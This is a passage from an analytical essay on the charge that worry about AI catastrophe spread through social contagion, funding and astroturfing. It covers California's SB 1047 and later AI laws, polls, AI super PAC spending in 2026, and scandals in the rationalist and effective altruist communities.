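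These quotations are embarrassing, and they support her complaint that some leaders were less than open with newcomers. They also count against the claim that donors created the concern, because members were already trying to spread it in 2011 and Open Philanthropy made AI a priority only in 2016. The main donor got the belief from the movement, whether by contagion or persuasion, before funding the movement's growth.

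Stuart Russell's concern also came before the funding. He agreed publicly in 2014 that there was a problem with AI's goals, and Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch his centre at Berkeley two years later. The grant let him hire people and train students, but it can't explain why he was already worried.

His students are harder to judge. Paid jobs already existed for anyone who entered the field after about 2016, so the order of events can't show whether they came for the argument or came for the job and adopted the argument later. The same is true of congressional staff who first heard about AI catastrophe from a Horizon fellow in their office. Timing shows that the early believers weren't bought, but they are a small part of the field today.

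The timing does support the claim that funding determined who was heard. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to effective altruists, told Politico that groups like Open Philanthropy had begun to build a policy network nearly ten years earlier, "when it wasn't on anyone's radar". When Congress suddenly wanted advice in 2023 because of ChatGPT, that network had people ready to give it. Researchers who cared about bias and privacy were still, in Politico's words, "slowly building their own network", and those who thought the whole danger imaginary had hardly begun to build one.

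## Doomer cult and astroturfing charges in fights over AI bills, 2023 to 2025

Once legislators began writing bills about AI catastrophe, critics accused the bills' supporters of being a cult whose members had talked each other into worrying about it. They called these supporters "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people worried about AI catastrophe. Critics also accused them of astroturfing, which means passing off paid or centrally organised advocacy as spontaneous public feeling.

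Whether advocacy is astroturfed depends on who pays for it and whether they hide it, which is a separate question from whether the advocates copied their beliefs from other people. A lobbyist with a secret donor may have worked through the whole argument about AI, while an unpaid volunteer who writes to her senator may be repeating what her housemate told her. Financial records could expose the lobbyist's donor, but they would not show how the volunteer came to her view.

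### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in early 2024. It covered only models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. According to a June 2024 analysis by the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, this was roughly ten times the computation used to train any model then in existence.

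The June version would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model and to be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", and from 2028 they would also have needed an outside audit. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and similar harm from a model that committed serious crimes on its own. So someone could support the bill because they feared terrorists and hackers, without believing that AI would escape human control.

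Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; the youth movement Encode Justice; and the progressive group Economic Security California Action. Astral Codex Ten reports that the progressives mainly wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, and that someone made a deal to combine it with the safety rules.

### "EA just doing EA things"

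*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things". The newsletter From the New World claimed that the bill served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors".

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, made the fullest case in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that effective altruists had created "a kind of doomer echo chamber" by building so many nonprofits and publications. The Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and Ball said the Center and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had drafted the bill "in all but name". Open Philanthropy had also given about $5 million to the campaign for more housing, a cause Wiener championed.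 Some of that money went to a group that sponsored one of his housing bills.

Hendrycks also had a possible conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which Pirate Wires described as selling AI safety compliance, and the bill might have created customers for the company. He responded that he would divest and stay on as an unpaid adviser (Fortune, 2024).

This is good evidence that the sponsors had money and access to Wiener. But the housing grants have no bearing on why anyone worried about AI, and advocacy groups often help write the bills they sponsor.

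Ball's comparison of Sacramento with Washington is more relevant to copying. He argued that after ChatGPT came out, legislators "not knowing any better" took advice from doomers because nobody else had turned up. The U.S. Senate then held forums with more than 150 people from universities, companies, unions and elsewhere. In May 2024 its working group on AI largely advised against rushing into heavy regulation of models. Ball said Sacramento never went through this process. If lawmakers became less alarmed after hearing the other side, many of them had probably taken the doomers' warnings on trust.

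However, the working group's advice was about regulation, and a senator could follow it while remaining just as worried. California's legislators also heard many objections before the final vote. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May and the final version 29–9. Some senators may have changed their minds, but most voted for the bill after months of loud opposition, and by then Wiener had amended it to meet some of the complaints.

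### What persuaded the supporters

Wiener answered that the bill "began as a grassroots effort with help from folks in SF's hacker houses", the shared homes of young programmers (Albergotti, 2024, *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*). He told Semafor that he had spent nearly a year meeting people with varied perspectives. Astral Codex Ten adds that he had attended San Francisco "A.I. salons", and that the blogger's former girlfriend had been asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and later heard that the senator had taken her words to heart.

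This is a reasonable reply to the charge of astroturfing, since there is no sign that anyone paid the people at those salons to pretend to be worried. But it does not rebut the charge of contagion, because it describes an idea passing from a Bay Area social scene to a politician through personal contact. Whether Wiener merely copied the idea depends on how he examined it afterwards. His amendments show that he responded to objections about the rules, but they are much weaker evidence of how he judged the danger. Ng complained that Wiener "didn't say much" when they spoke.

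In its analysis, the committee thinks independently about the bill's details but defers to industry insiders on the danger. For example, it found that one clause would have required developers to certify that a model was harmless before training it, and proposed deleting the clause. On the danger, the analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, and later repeats the letter's phrase about loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Deferring to insiders who criticise their own industry is sensible, but the committee's agreement then adds little evidence beyond their letter.

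Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people could support SB 1047 without finding "AI-terminator" stories plausible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that a supporter needn't be a "Yudkowskyan doomer". Ball himself pointed out that some of the actors who signed a letter for the bill dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. The number of supporters is therefore a poor measure of how many people believe in AI catastrophe, whether or not they picked up the belief from others.

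Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, is the best example of someone changing his mind for his own reasons. He had dismissed most dramatic claims about AI as hype, partly because they came from people who had oversold cryptocurrency. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he changed his view because he used the technology and kept finding it "very powerful". He now fears autonomous weapons, engineered viruses and some new catastrophe from a badly programmed AI. He is only one person, and most of his fears are about misuse, but he changed his mind despite distrusting the people making the claims.

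People worried about AI catastrophe also disagreed publicly over SB 1047. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that the bill came too early, and the company proposed changes to it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of "lobbying to gut SB1047". Albergotti notes that Jaan Tallinn had helped to found the institute and had supplied Anthropic's initial funding. Having a donor in common evidently didn't make the two organisations agree on the bill. Both still thought advanced AI could be catastrophic, so their disagreement over the bill doesn't show how independently they had reached that view.

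### Seven polls

Each camp also claimed to speak for the public. The American Prospect traced several of the polls to groups that wanted a particular result. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, reported another poll in its release *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter regulation, ran four of the seven polls below and says it aims to "both gauge and shape public opinion".

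| Date (2024) | Who was behind the poll | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% | not reported |
| July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AIPI | 65% | not reported |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AIPI | 70% | not reported |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with wording agreed with Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |
| September (nationwide) | Economic Security Project Action | 80% | not reported |

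The Chamber's result is the outlier because of how it worded its question. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, told voters that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and gave no argument in the bill's favour. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The bill exempted any company that spent less than $100 million on training a model, and few small startups could afford to spend that much.

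The September poll is the most trustworthy, because an opponent of the bill helped write the question. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the wording, which includes both sides' arguments. In another question, AIPI had put the doomer charge to voters directly, telling them that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering". About six in ten still supported the bill, according to AIPI (2024).

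These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that only a doomer minority wanted the bill. But support was 34 percentage points higher in the September poll than in the Chamber's, taken a month earlier, so many voters were probably reacting to the description they had just read. The voters also did not necessarily share the sponsors' worries. In the September poll, 54% were more concerned about bad actors using AI, and 31% about Big Tech gaining too much power. Neither answer was about AI escaping control, and no pollster asked people where their concern had come from.

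### A veto that didn't mention doomers

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without calling its supporters a cult or questioning their motives. In his message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.

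Wiener replied through his office that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Astral Codex Ten described the stated reasons as an excuse and suggested that rich donors had influenced Newsom, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election. The blog offers no direct evidence that Conway decided the matter. Its suspicion, like Ball's about Wiener, is an inference about a politician's motives based on his associates.

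### The fights of 2025

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to the federal budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. A doomer minority is a poor explanation for such a lopsided vote, and many of the moratorium's opponents had other worries. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, published by the children's online safety group Common Sense Media, found that 59% of voters opposed the moratorium. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. The group had an interest in that result, but its concern was protecting children and had little to do with human extinction.

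Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which drew on the report of a working group that Newsom had set up after vetoing the earlier bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill narrower because it required the largest developers to publish their safety plans without specifying their contents. Newsom signed it in autumn 2025. Anthropic had endorsed it, OpenAI said it was "pleased", and Meta called it a step in the right direction. These statements made it harder to portray the bill as the work of a fringe, although companies often praise laws they have failed to stop.

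New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December. Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, has a master's degree in computer science, so he was better placed than most legislators to check the argument for himself.

During the fight over SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including Encode (formerly Encode Justice), to find out who was funding its critics. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to change from a nonprofit structure, and OpenAI suspected him of secretly backing groups that opposed it. Calvin, by then a lawyer at Encode, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a demand for documents, including private messages about SB 53. He said that Musk didn't fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.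 Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, also denied receiving money from Musk. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, so it was fair to ask who was behind the group.

The subpoenas are the clearest example of an astroturfing charge that has almost nothing to do with whether people copied their beliefs from others. If OpenAI had found that Musk funded Encode, it would have shown that Encode had misled the public about its funding. Even then, Calvin could have had sound reasons for his views, and he had been working for SB 1047 before the dispute began. Private messages might conceivably reveal what people really believed, but OpenAI said it wanted to find out who was paying.

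### Fear as a business strategy

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes regulation in its own favour, for instance by supporting requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Sacks held Anthropic "principally responsible" for the wave of state bills. A few weeks later he also attacked the movement's donors and their "Doomer Industrial Complex".

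Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, replied that working with startups had shaped the company's views on regulation and that Anthropic wanted a federal standard. Amodei added a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good reply to the claim that the law would crush startups, though a rule can still favour Anthropic over competitors of its own size.

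Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that Anthropic alone was behind the state laws. The company spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, but it had opposed the first version of SB 1047. House Science Committee Democrats had raised the capture theory during the fight over that bill, warning that it could entrench the largest AI companies. Three of those companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta, then opposed it. The bill probably would have hurt their interests, though they may have misjudged them.

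The charges of capture and contagion are also hard to combine, because a company that spreads fear to hurt its rivals doesn't have to believe its own warnings, while someone who has caught a belief from friends is sincere. Both could be true if cynics at Anthropic were frightening sincere people elsewhere, which would fit Andreessen's division of AI's critics into bootleggers and Baptists. To show this, Sacks would need evidence that Anthropic's leaders privately thought the danger was small, and his post offered none. Amodei was already working on AI safety at OpenAI years before Anthropic had any rivals.

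### The same charge against industry

Supporters of regulation accused the industry of manufacturing opinion too. During the SB 1047 fight, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of "little tech", although, as The American Prospect pointed out, both had invested in OpenAI. Each hired a lobbyist with ties to Newsom. Many startup engineers signed an *Open Letter* calling for a veto, as did a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and a director of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group. The letter was organised advocacy, but it did little to hide industry involvement, since those two signatories gave their affiliations.

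The bill's supporters used similar methods. Their campaign page, *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, supplied a ready-made message to the governor with blanks for the sender's name and town. A thousand copies of such a message would show that a thousand people cared enough to send it, but not that each had their own reasons. The same is true of letters that companies write for their users to send.

Build American AI, a nonprofit in the industry's largest political network, Leading the Future, comes closer to astroturfing in the strict sense. According to Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, the nonprofit runs advertising campaigns and "grassroots" organising against stricter regulation, presents them as broad public support, and does not have to disclose its donors. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according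 to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Intercept investigation (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Some donors on the safety side are also hidden, because Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, doesn't have to name its funders. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the group for this, since its allies demand openness from AI companies. Anthropic announced its own gifts to the group. In September 2026, the Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, and complained that the money drowned out ordinary voters.

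### The money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light federal rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The rival Public First network supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports a condition that the money not be spent on elections. Such a gift can still free other money for campaigning.

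*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November 2026, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from its opponents. Another tracker, cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), put the total at $79 million. The opponents' higher spending complicates the picture of a rich industry facing a poor movement. But their $44.4 million includes money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who mostly object to who controls AI, so it doesn't show how much people who fear extinction spent.

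The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, while Public First and other groups on the safety side spent $19 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Lasher had promised much the same AI regulation as Bores and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg.

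In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, including a Senate race in South Carolina where it had backed the Republican. It won mainly in safe seats and finished with more than $20 million unspent. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so the results are weak evidence that either side's money, or voters' views on AI, decided these races.

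Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a message to other politicians. In his account, Leading the Future wanted to show that it would punish anyone who regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First wanted to show that it would protect those who led the push for rules. If he is right, the money gives politicians on both sides a reason to say things about AI that they haven't thought through. A senator who warns about AI catastrophe to win Public First's support, or scoffs at it to avoid an attack from Leading the Future, tells voters very little about how dangerous AI is.

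## Bay Area social circles and the community's scandals

In March 2023, Ellen Huet reported for Bloomberg Businessweek on people in the Bay Area who plainly believe in the danger of AI catastrophe and have built their lives around it. Many of them shared houses, dated one another and worked for organisations that their friends ran or funded. Eight women told her that sexual harassment and abuse were common in these circles.

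Some of Huet's interviewees also gave firsthand accounts of social contagion. They said they had become convinced that AI would end the world, or terrified that it would, because everyone around them was.

But belief and fear can spread separately. Someone can accept the argument about AI for years without losing sleep and panic only when her housemates do, in which case she caught the fear from them but not the belief. People's memories are also poor evidence of why they came to believe something, because those who have dropped a belief tend to attribute it to the company they kept, while those who still hold it tend to credit the arguments.

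The women's allegations are evidence of how men behaved and how organisations handled complaints, not of where anyone's view of AI came from. But the living arrangements connect the two subjects, because a woman whose landlord, manager and boyfriend all expect AI catastrophe risks a lot by doubting it aloud, much as she would by reporting one of them for harassment.

### Demons at Leverage Research

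*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), by Ozy Brennan, draws on interviews with ten people who had been associated with troubled groups on the edges of the rationalist community. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend, so Brennan had unusual access but little distance from the subject.

One of the groups was Leverage Research, led by Geoff Anders. It developed a theory of psychology meant to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Staff practiced what they called debugging, questioning one another for hours to find and fix faults in their thinking. Some came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time many researchers came to believe in the occult, and rival factions eventually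 fought each other with rituals.

Leverage is the clearest case in these communities of a strange belief spreading by contact. Its researchers lived together, mostly dated within the group, and relied on it for meals, therapy and even handling their mail. They also came from a community that prized careful reasoning, which evidently didn't protect them.

However, the research groups at Leverage that had a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while those that spent their days on psychological debugging did worst. People weren't assigned to these groups at random, but the pattern makes sense, because it is easier to tell that a product doesn't work than that a theory about a colleague's hidden motives is wrong. Work on AI risk includes both experiments on real models, which can surprise the people who run them, and conversations about what a superintelligence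 would want, which usually can't.

The belief in demons also did not spread to the wider rationalist community. Leverage's members found that they had to justify or apologise for their group at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them. If rationalists simply believed whatever clever friends told them, more of them should have come to believe in demons. Because they rejected that belief, their concern about AI carries some weight, though they may have rejected it because Leverage was unpopular.

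### Pressure at MIRI

In 2021, Zoe Curzi published an account of working at Leverage. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, responded with *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), in which she argued that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around those two organisations.

Taylor's most useful evidence concerns AI timelines. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in early 2017, another attendee told her that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was five to fifteen years away, and the leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner. They all had the same new evidence, too, since DeepMind's program AlphaGo had recently beaten some of the world's best Go players. The forecast covered 2022 to 2032, so it may still turn out to be right even though it spread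 partly from person to person.

One person noticed that his timeline estimates only ever got shorter, so he immediately shortened them to where he expected them to end up. This is sound in principle, because someone who knows which way his opinion will move should move it now. But if his estimates had been falling because his friends' were, he was giving in to their influence in advance.

MIRI then made much of its research secret. Taylor says researchers were not supposed even to ask one another what they were working on. This rule brought people in the same office close to the conditions for an information cascade, because rationalists, who usually publish their reasons, could not do so for research that nobody could discuss.

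Taylor doubted that human-level AI was close, and colleagues put a lot of effort into changing her mind. Someone in the community told her that to hold this view she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky, though Taylor adds that Yudkowsky himself would reject that way of arguing. People also discouraged her from publishing a forecast, arguing that a real discussion of the subject among rationalists would make AI arrive sooner. Their discouragement kept her dissenting estimate from people who might have learned from it.

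She also recalls Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, complaining that a man named Michael Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took this to mean that the community needed to agree on its leaders. Salamon said years later that she had worried about Vassar lowering people's opinions and never raising them. On either reading, people were paying close attention to how much their colleagues respected Yudkowsky. Taylor suspected that selection also played a part, and that MIRI would probably not have hired her if she had been someone who trusted her own judgement over an organisation's.

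Taylor's post also described her psychotic episode in October 2017 and at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the circle around MIRI and CFAR. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that most of the people involved had ties to a group around Vassar, a former head of MIRI, or to an offshoot of it. He said the group taught people to distrust MIRI, CFAR and society in general. He also said he lacked hard evidence for all of this, and one person who thought the discussion might be about them denied that Vassar had caused their breakdown. *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor's response, connected her breakdown to frightening thought experiments that came with her job.

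These posts are not enough to establish what made anyone ill. But Taylor describes people growing more alarmed about AI under pressure from those close to them, and Alexander describes people losing faith in MIRI in the same way. If both are right, contagion in this circle worked both for and against MIRI, the main AI safety organisation.

Taylor's post had a score above 200 before Alexander commented and fell to 61 afterwards, while his comment reached 382. Readers may have learned something from the comment that changed their minds, or they may have trusted Alexander because of his reputation.

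### What CFAR set out to teach

CFAR had announced in December 2016 that its workshops on clear thinking would now serve AI safety. It summed up its approach as "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the error in a forecaster's probabilities. CFAR meant that it would make people more accurate and leave it to others to spread a message. It wrote that AI safety suffered more from poor collective thinking than from a shortage of people endorsing a "spreadable viewpoint" cut off from the reasoning behind it. Endorsing a viewpoint in that way is very nearly copying, and CFAR was warning against it.

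A few days later, in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), Salamon promised that staff would give students the information they would want, even if it might lead them to a conclusion the staff thought wrong. Staff would also avoid any method that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". This is a good rule for telling argument from manipulation, since a sound argument still works on someone who knows that the speaker wants to persuade them. Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up" with two colleagues who joined in 2012 hoping to build an organisation with no favoured cause.

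Several supporters were unhappy. One feared that students would feel more pressure to accept the consensus on AI without thinking it through. Another, who had attended an early CFAR camp in 2011, expected that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that supported the worry. Their students could then think for themselves and still make the same mistakes.

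From 2012 to 2020 CFAR ran about sixty events for close to two thousand people. CFAR (2025) says it played "a significant role" in forming the rationality and AI safety communities, and its fundraising page says the workshops helped prompt many people to move to the Bay Area and take up AI safety work. A charity asking for donations has a reason to exaggerate its influence. But in a much less flattering discussion in 2021, Salamon had accepted that for a few years CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. One series of workshops was openly part of MIRI's recruitment. About a quarter of that series was Circling, an intimate group exercise in which people talk about what they are feeling towards one another, so staff heard applicants' private troubles while deciding whether to select them.

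Salamon now regrets what she calls "narrative syncing", in which people seem to be exchanging facts but are settling on a story for the group to share. She denies that CFAR neglected its duty of care to participants. A former colleague disagrees, and says that some staff had their own agendas, which they often didn't make explicit. By its leaders' own account, CFAR deliberately steered people towards AI safety. Whether its students copied the belief depends on how well Salamon and her staff kept their 2016 promises, which narrative syncing could have led them to break without noticing.

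### Trust in Sam Bankman-Fried

The collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX in November 2022 is the best-documented scandal because it led to a criminal trial. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, after several of his closest colleagues had pleaded guilty.

Carla Zoe Cremer, who had already criticised effective altruists for deferring to their leaders, wrote about the Bankman-Fried affair before the trial in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). In 2018 a senior effective altruist had suggested that she trade cryptocurrency to benefit the movement's causes, and she went to Oxford to meet Bankman-Fried, where she noticed "strange vibes". Allegations of shady conduct were apparently easy to find, yet people who specialised in unlikely disasters took his money and associated with him. Cremer thinks that many younger members assumed the movement's cleverest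 people had checked the details.

That would be the kind of deference that makes a crowd's opinion weak evidence. But professional investors with no connection to effective altruism trusted Bankman-Fried too, so the mistake does little to distinguish the movement from other people impressed by a young billionaire. The mistake was also about one man's honesty, and nobody's reasons for thinking that AI might escape control depended on his financial accounts.

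Cremer has better evidence about AI in a document leaked to her in 2019. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism had drafted a system for scoring attendees at its conferences by their expected long-term value. It gave low scores to people working on global poverty or climate change, and the highest scores to people working on AI or for the movement's own organisations. The person behind it told Cremer that the centre had dropped the idea. If the centre had used it, staff would have been selecting people who already prioritised AI.

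Cremer also says that after she and a co-author criticised research on existential risk in 2021, about a dozen effective altruists thanked her in private. One admitted to having been too cowardly to speak publicly. Outsiders who relied on members' public statements would not have seen this support. She still thinks it is a mistake to dismiss effective altruism as a cult.

### The Zizians

The Zizians were a small group of vegan anarchists around a blogger known as Ziz LaSota. They had broken with CFAR's circle because they considered it corrupt. Brennan says the group has been linked to six violent deaths. The newsletter Read Max wrote early in 2025 that it was "implicated in at least six murders", which is an overstatement. The Ruffian reports that one of the dead was a Zizian killed in a gun battle in Vermont, in which a Border Patrol agent also died. The others included the parents of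 another member, shot in their home in Pennsylvania, and Curtis Lind, a California landlord who was the main witness in a case against several Zizians. When Brennan wrote in August 2025, Maximilian Snyder was accused of murdering Lind, and no jury had reached a verdict on any of the killings.

Brennan traces the Zizians' violence to their unusual reading of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. They had argued for years that a person should always escalate when threatened. This has some logic, because people are less likely to threaten someone known never to give in, but it works badly against a police officer who has already drawn a gun. Brennan admits to speculating about the group's inner workings, since it has no former members to interview, but considers the evidence unequivocal that this belief drove the violence.

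Snyder never met LaSota, according to The Ruffian, and seems to have known her ideas mainly from her blog. If the allegation against him is true, he reached the group's most extreme conclusion without living with its members or depending on them. A person under no social pressure can still follow an argument to a terrible conclusion. Evidence that someone came to worry about AI on their own would show that they didn't copy the worry from others, but it wouldn't show that they reasoned well.

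### Why there were so many

Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm, and Brennan blames several features of the community for the ones that went badly wrong. In his essays, Yudkowsky seems to promise that readers can learn to think well enough to solve their own problems and help save humanity. Some of the people this attracts are lonely, ill or out of work, and hope an authority will fix them and give them a part in the plan. They have also learned to distrust conventional experts. Taylor told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

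Rationalists also admire people who take ideas seriously and act on them even when that means breaking rules. Most people avoid the harm their worst conclusions could do by not acting on them. Isolation removes another protection, friends who say that an idea sounds mad. Brennan describes how the leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, dealt with followers who objected to his behaviour. He asked several other followers what they thought and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. If each of four people has only a 25% chance of taking the leader's side, there is a 68% chance that at least one will, and the objector never hears from the rest.

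In Brennan's explanation, fear of AI made people easier to exploit. People who expect human extinction soon find it hard to care about an ordinary career, but many of them lack the skills for AI research or policy. Some then attach themselves to any project that claims to help, or spend months trying to cure whatever is stopping them from being useful. On this account the belief came first, so a critic who finds it in an abusive group and concludes that the group produced it may have the order backwards.

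Brennan considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional", and one interviewee suspected that rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Nobody has counted the dysfunctional groups, so it is unknown whether the community has more than its share.

### From misconduct to belief

In the autumn of 2026, critics used this history to argue against the community's warnings. Duncan writes that the public needs to understand the people making the warnings to judge how grave those warnings are. Duncan also previews a story that includes coercive workshops and the splinter group linked to six deaths. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, goes much further, calling everyone in AI safety outside the Berkeley core "a smokescreen" for that core.

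Duncan has a point when the community asks outsiders to trust it. If a researcher says that secret work has convinced him of the danger, outsiders have to judge his claim mostly by his record and his friends' records. Those records matter much less when he publishes an experiment that anyone can repeat.

Some of the scandals are much better evidence of copying than others. Harassment happens in film studios, churches and physics departments, whether or not their members think for themselves. If it is 1.2 times as likely in a community that copies its beliefs as in one that doesn't, a reader who started with an even chance that most believers had copied should move to about 55%. Pressure on people who voice doubts is much more direct evidence. If it is three times as likely in a community that copies, the same reader should move to 75%. These ratios are invented, but the difference between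 them is why Taylor's report of an argument over timelines deserves more attention than anything in Gyges's title.

The scandals also overlap, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. Taylor worked at MIRI, had friends from Leverage and knew some of the Zizians. Much of the trouble she and Brennan describe took place over a few years in the social lives of a few hundred people. It is much stronger evidence about Berkeley around 2017 than about a researcher who read the arguments in another country.

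Gyges supplies some evidence against the simplest version of contagion. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon said in September 2026 that Yudkowsky's circle was "deep in their sex cult", and that he took what Yudkowsky said quite seriously. Gyges finds this pair of opinions absurd and very common. But Roon is judging Yudkowsky's ideas separately from his social life, as a careful listener should. Gyges also quotes Sam Altman crediting Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in building human-level AI. Altman and others therefore took from Yudkowsky the idea that AI would matter enormously, but they decided to build it, whereas people who merely copied him would have tried to stop it.

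Former members are a harder test, because they have given up much of the company that might have sustained their belief. Some lost the belief, as the president of Columbia's effective altruism club did within months of his retreat. Others left or fell out with an organisation but stayed concerned. Taylor wrote in 2021 that she wasn't sorry to have chosen MIRI over Google, despite everything she had described. The alumnus of the 2011 camp, a lawyer working on homelessness, expected to stop donating to CFAR but still called AI risk "a very important cause". Mike Blume joined an early rationalist house when he was depressed, lonely and unemployed, which is when a critic would expect someone to adopt a group's beliefs wholesale. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health.

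These are a handful of people who chose to speak, and a copied belief can outlast the friendships it came from. Still, their accounts make it unlikely that the concern persists only because people fear losing friends or a job. Brennan advises anyone still in the community who wonders about their own case to check the argument themselves, or talk to an outsider they didn't meet through the group, before accepting something because everyone seems to believe it.

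## The September 2026 resignation and the White House campaign against effective altruism

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 14 September President Trump called fear of an AI takeover a hoax, and by the next day the Pentagon was attacking effective altruism by name. The contagion charge had mostly concerned a few thousand people in places like Berkeley, Oxford and Washington, but officials were now using it to explain away a fear that had reached the general public.

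### A warning that was old news

Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes his thread of seven posts, which accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. His most quoted claim was that the people building AI, his own colleagues among them, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

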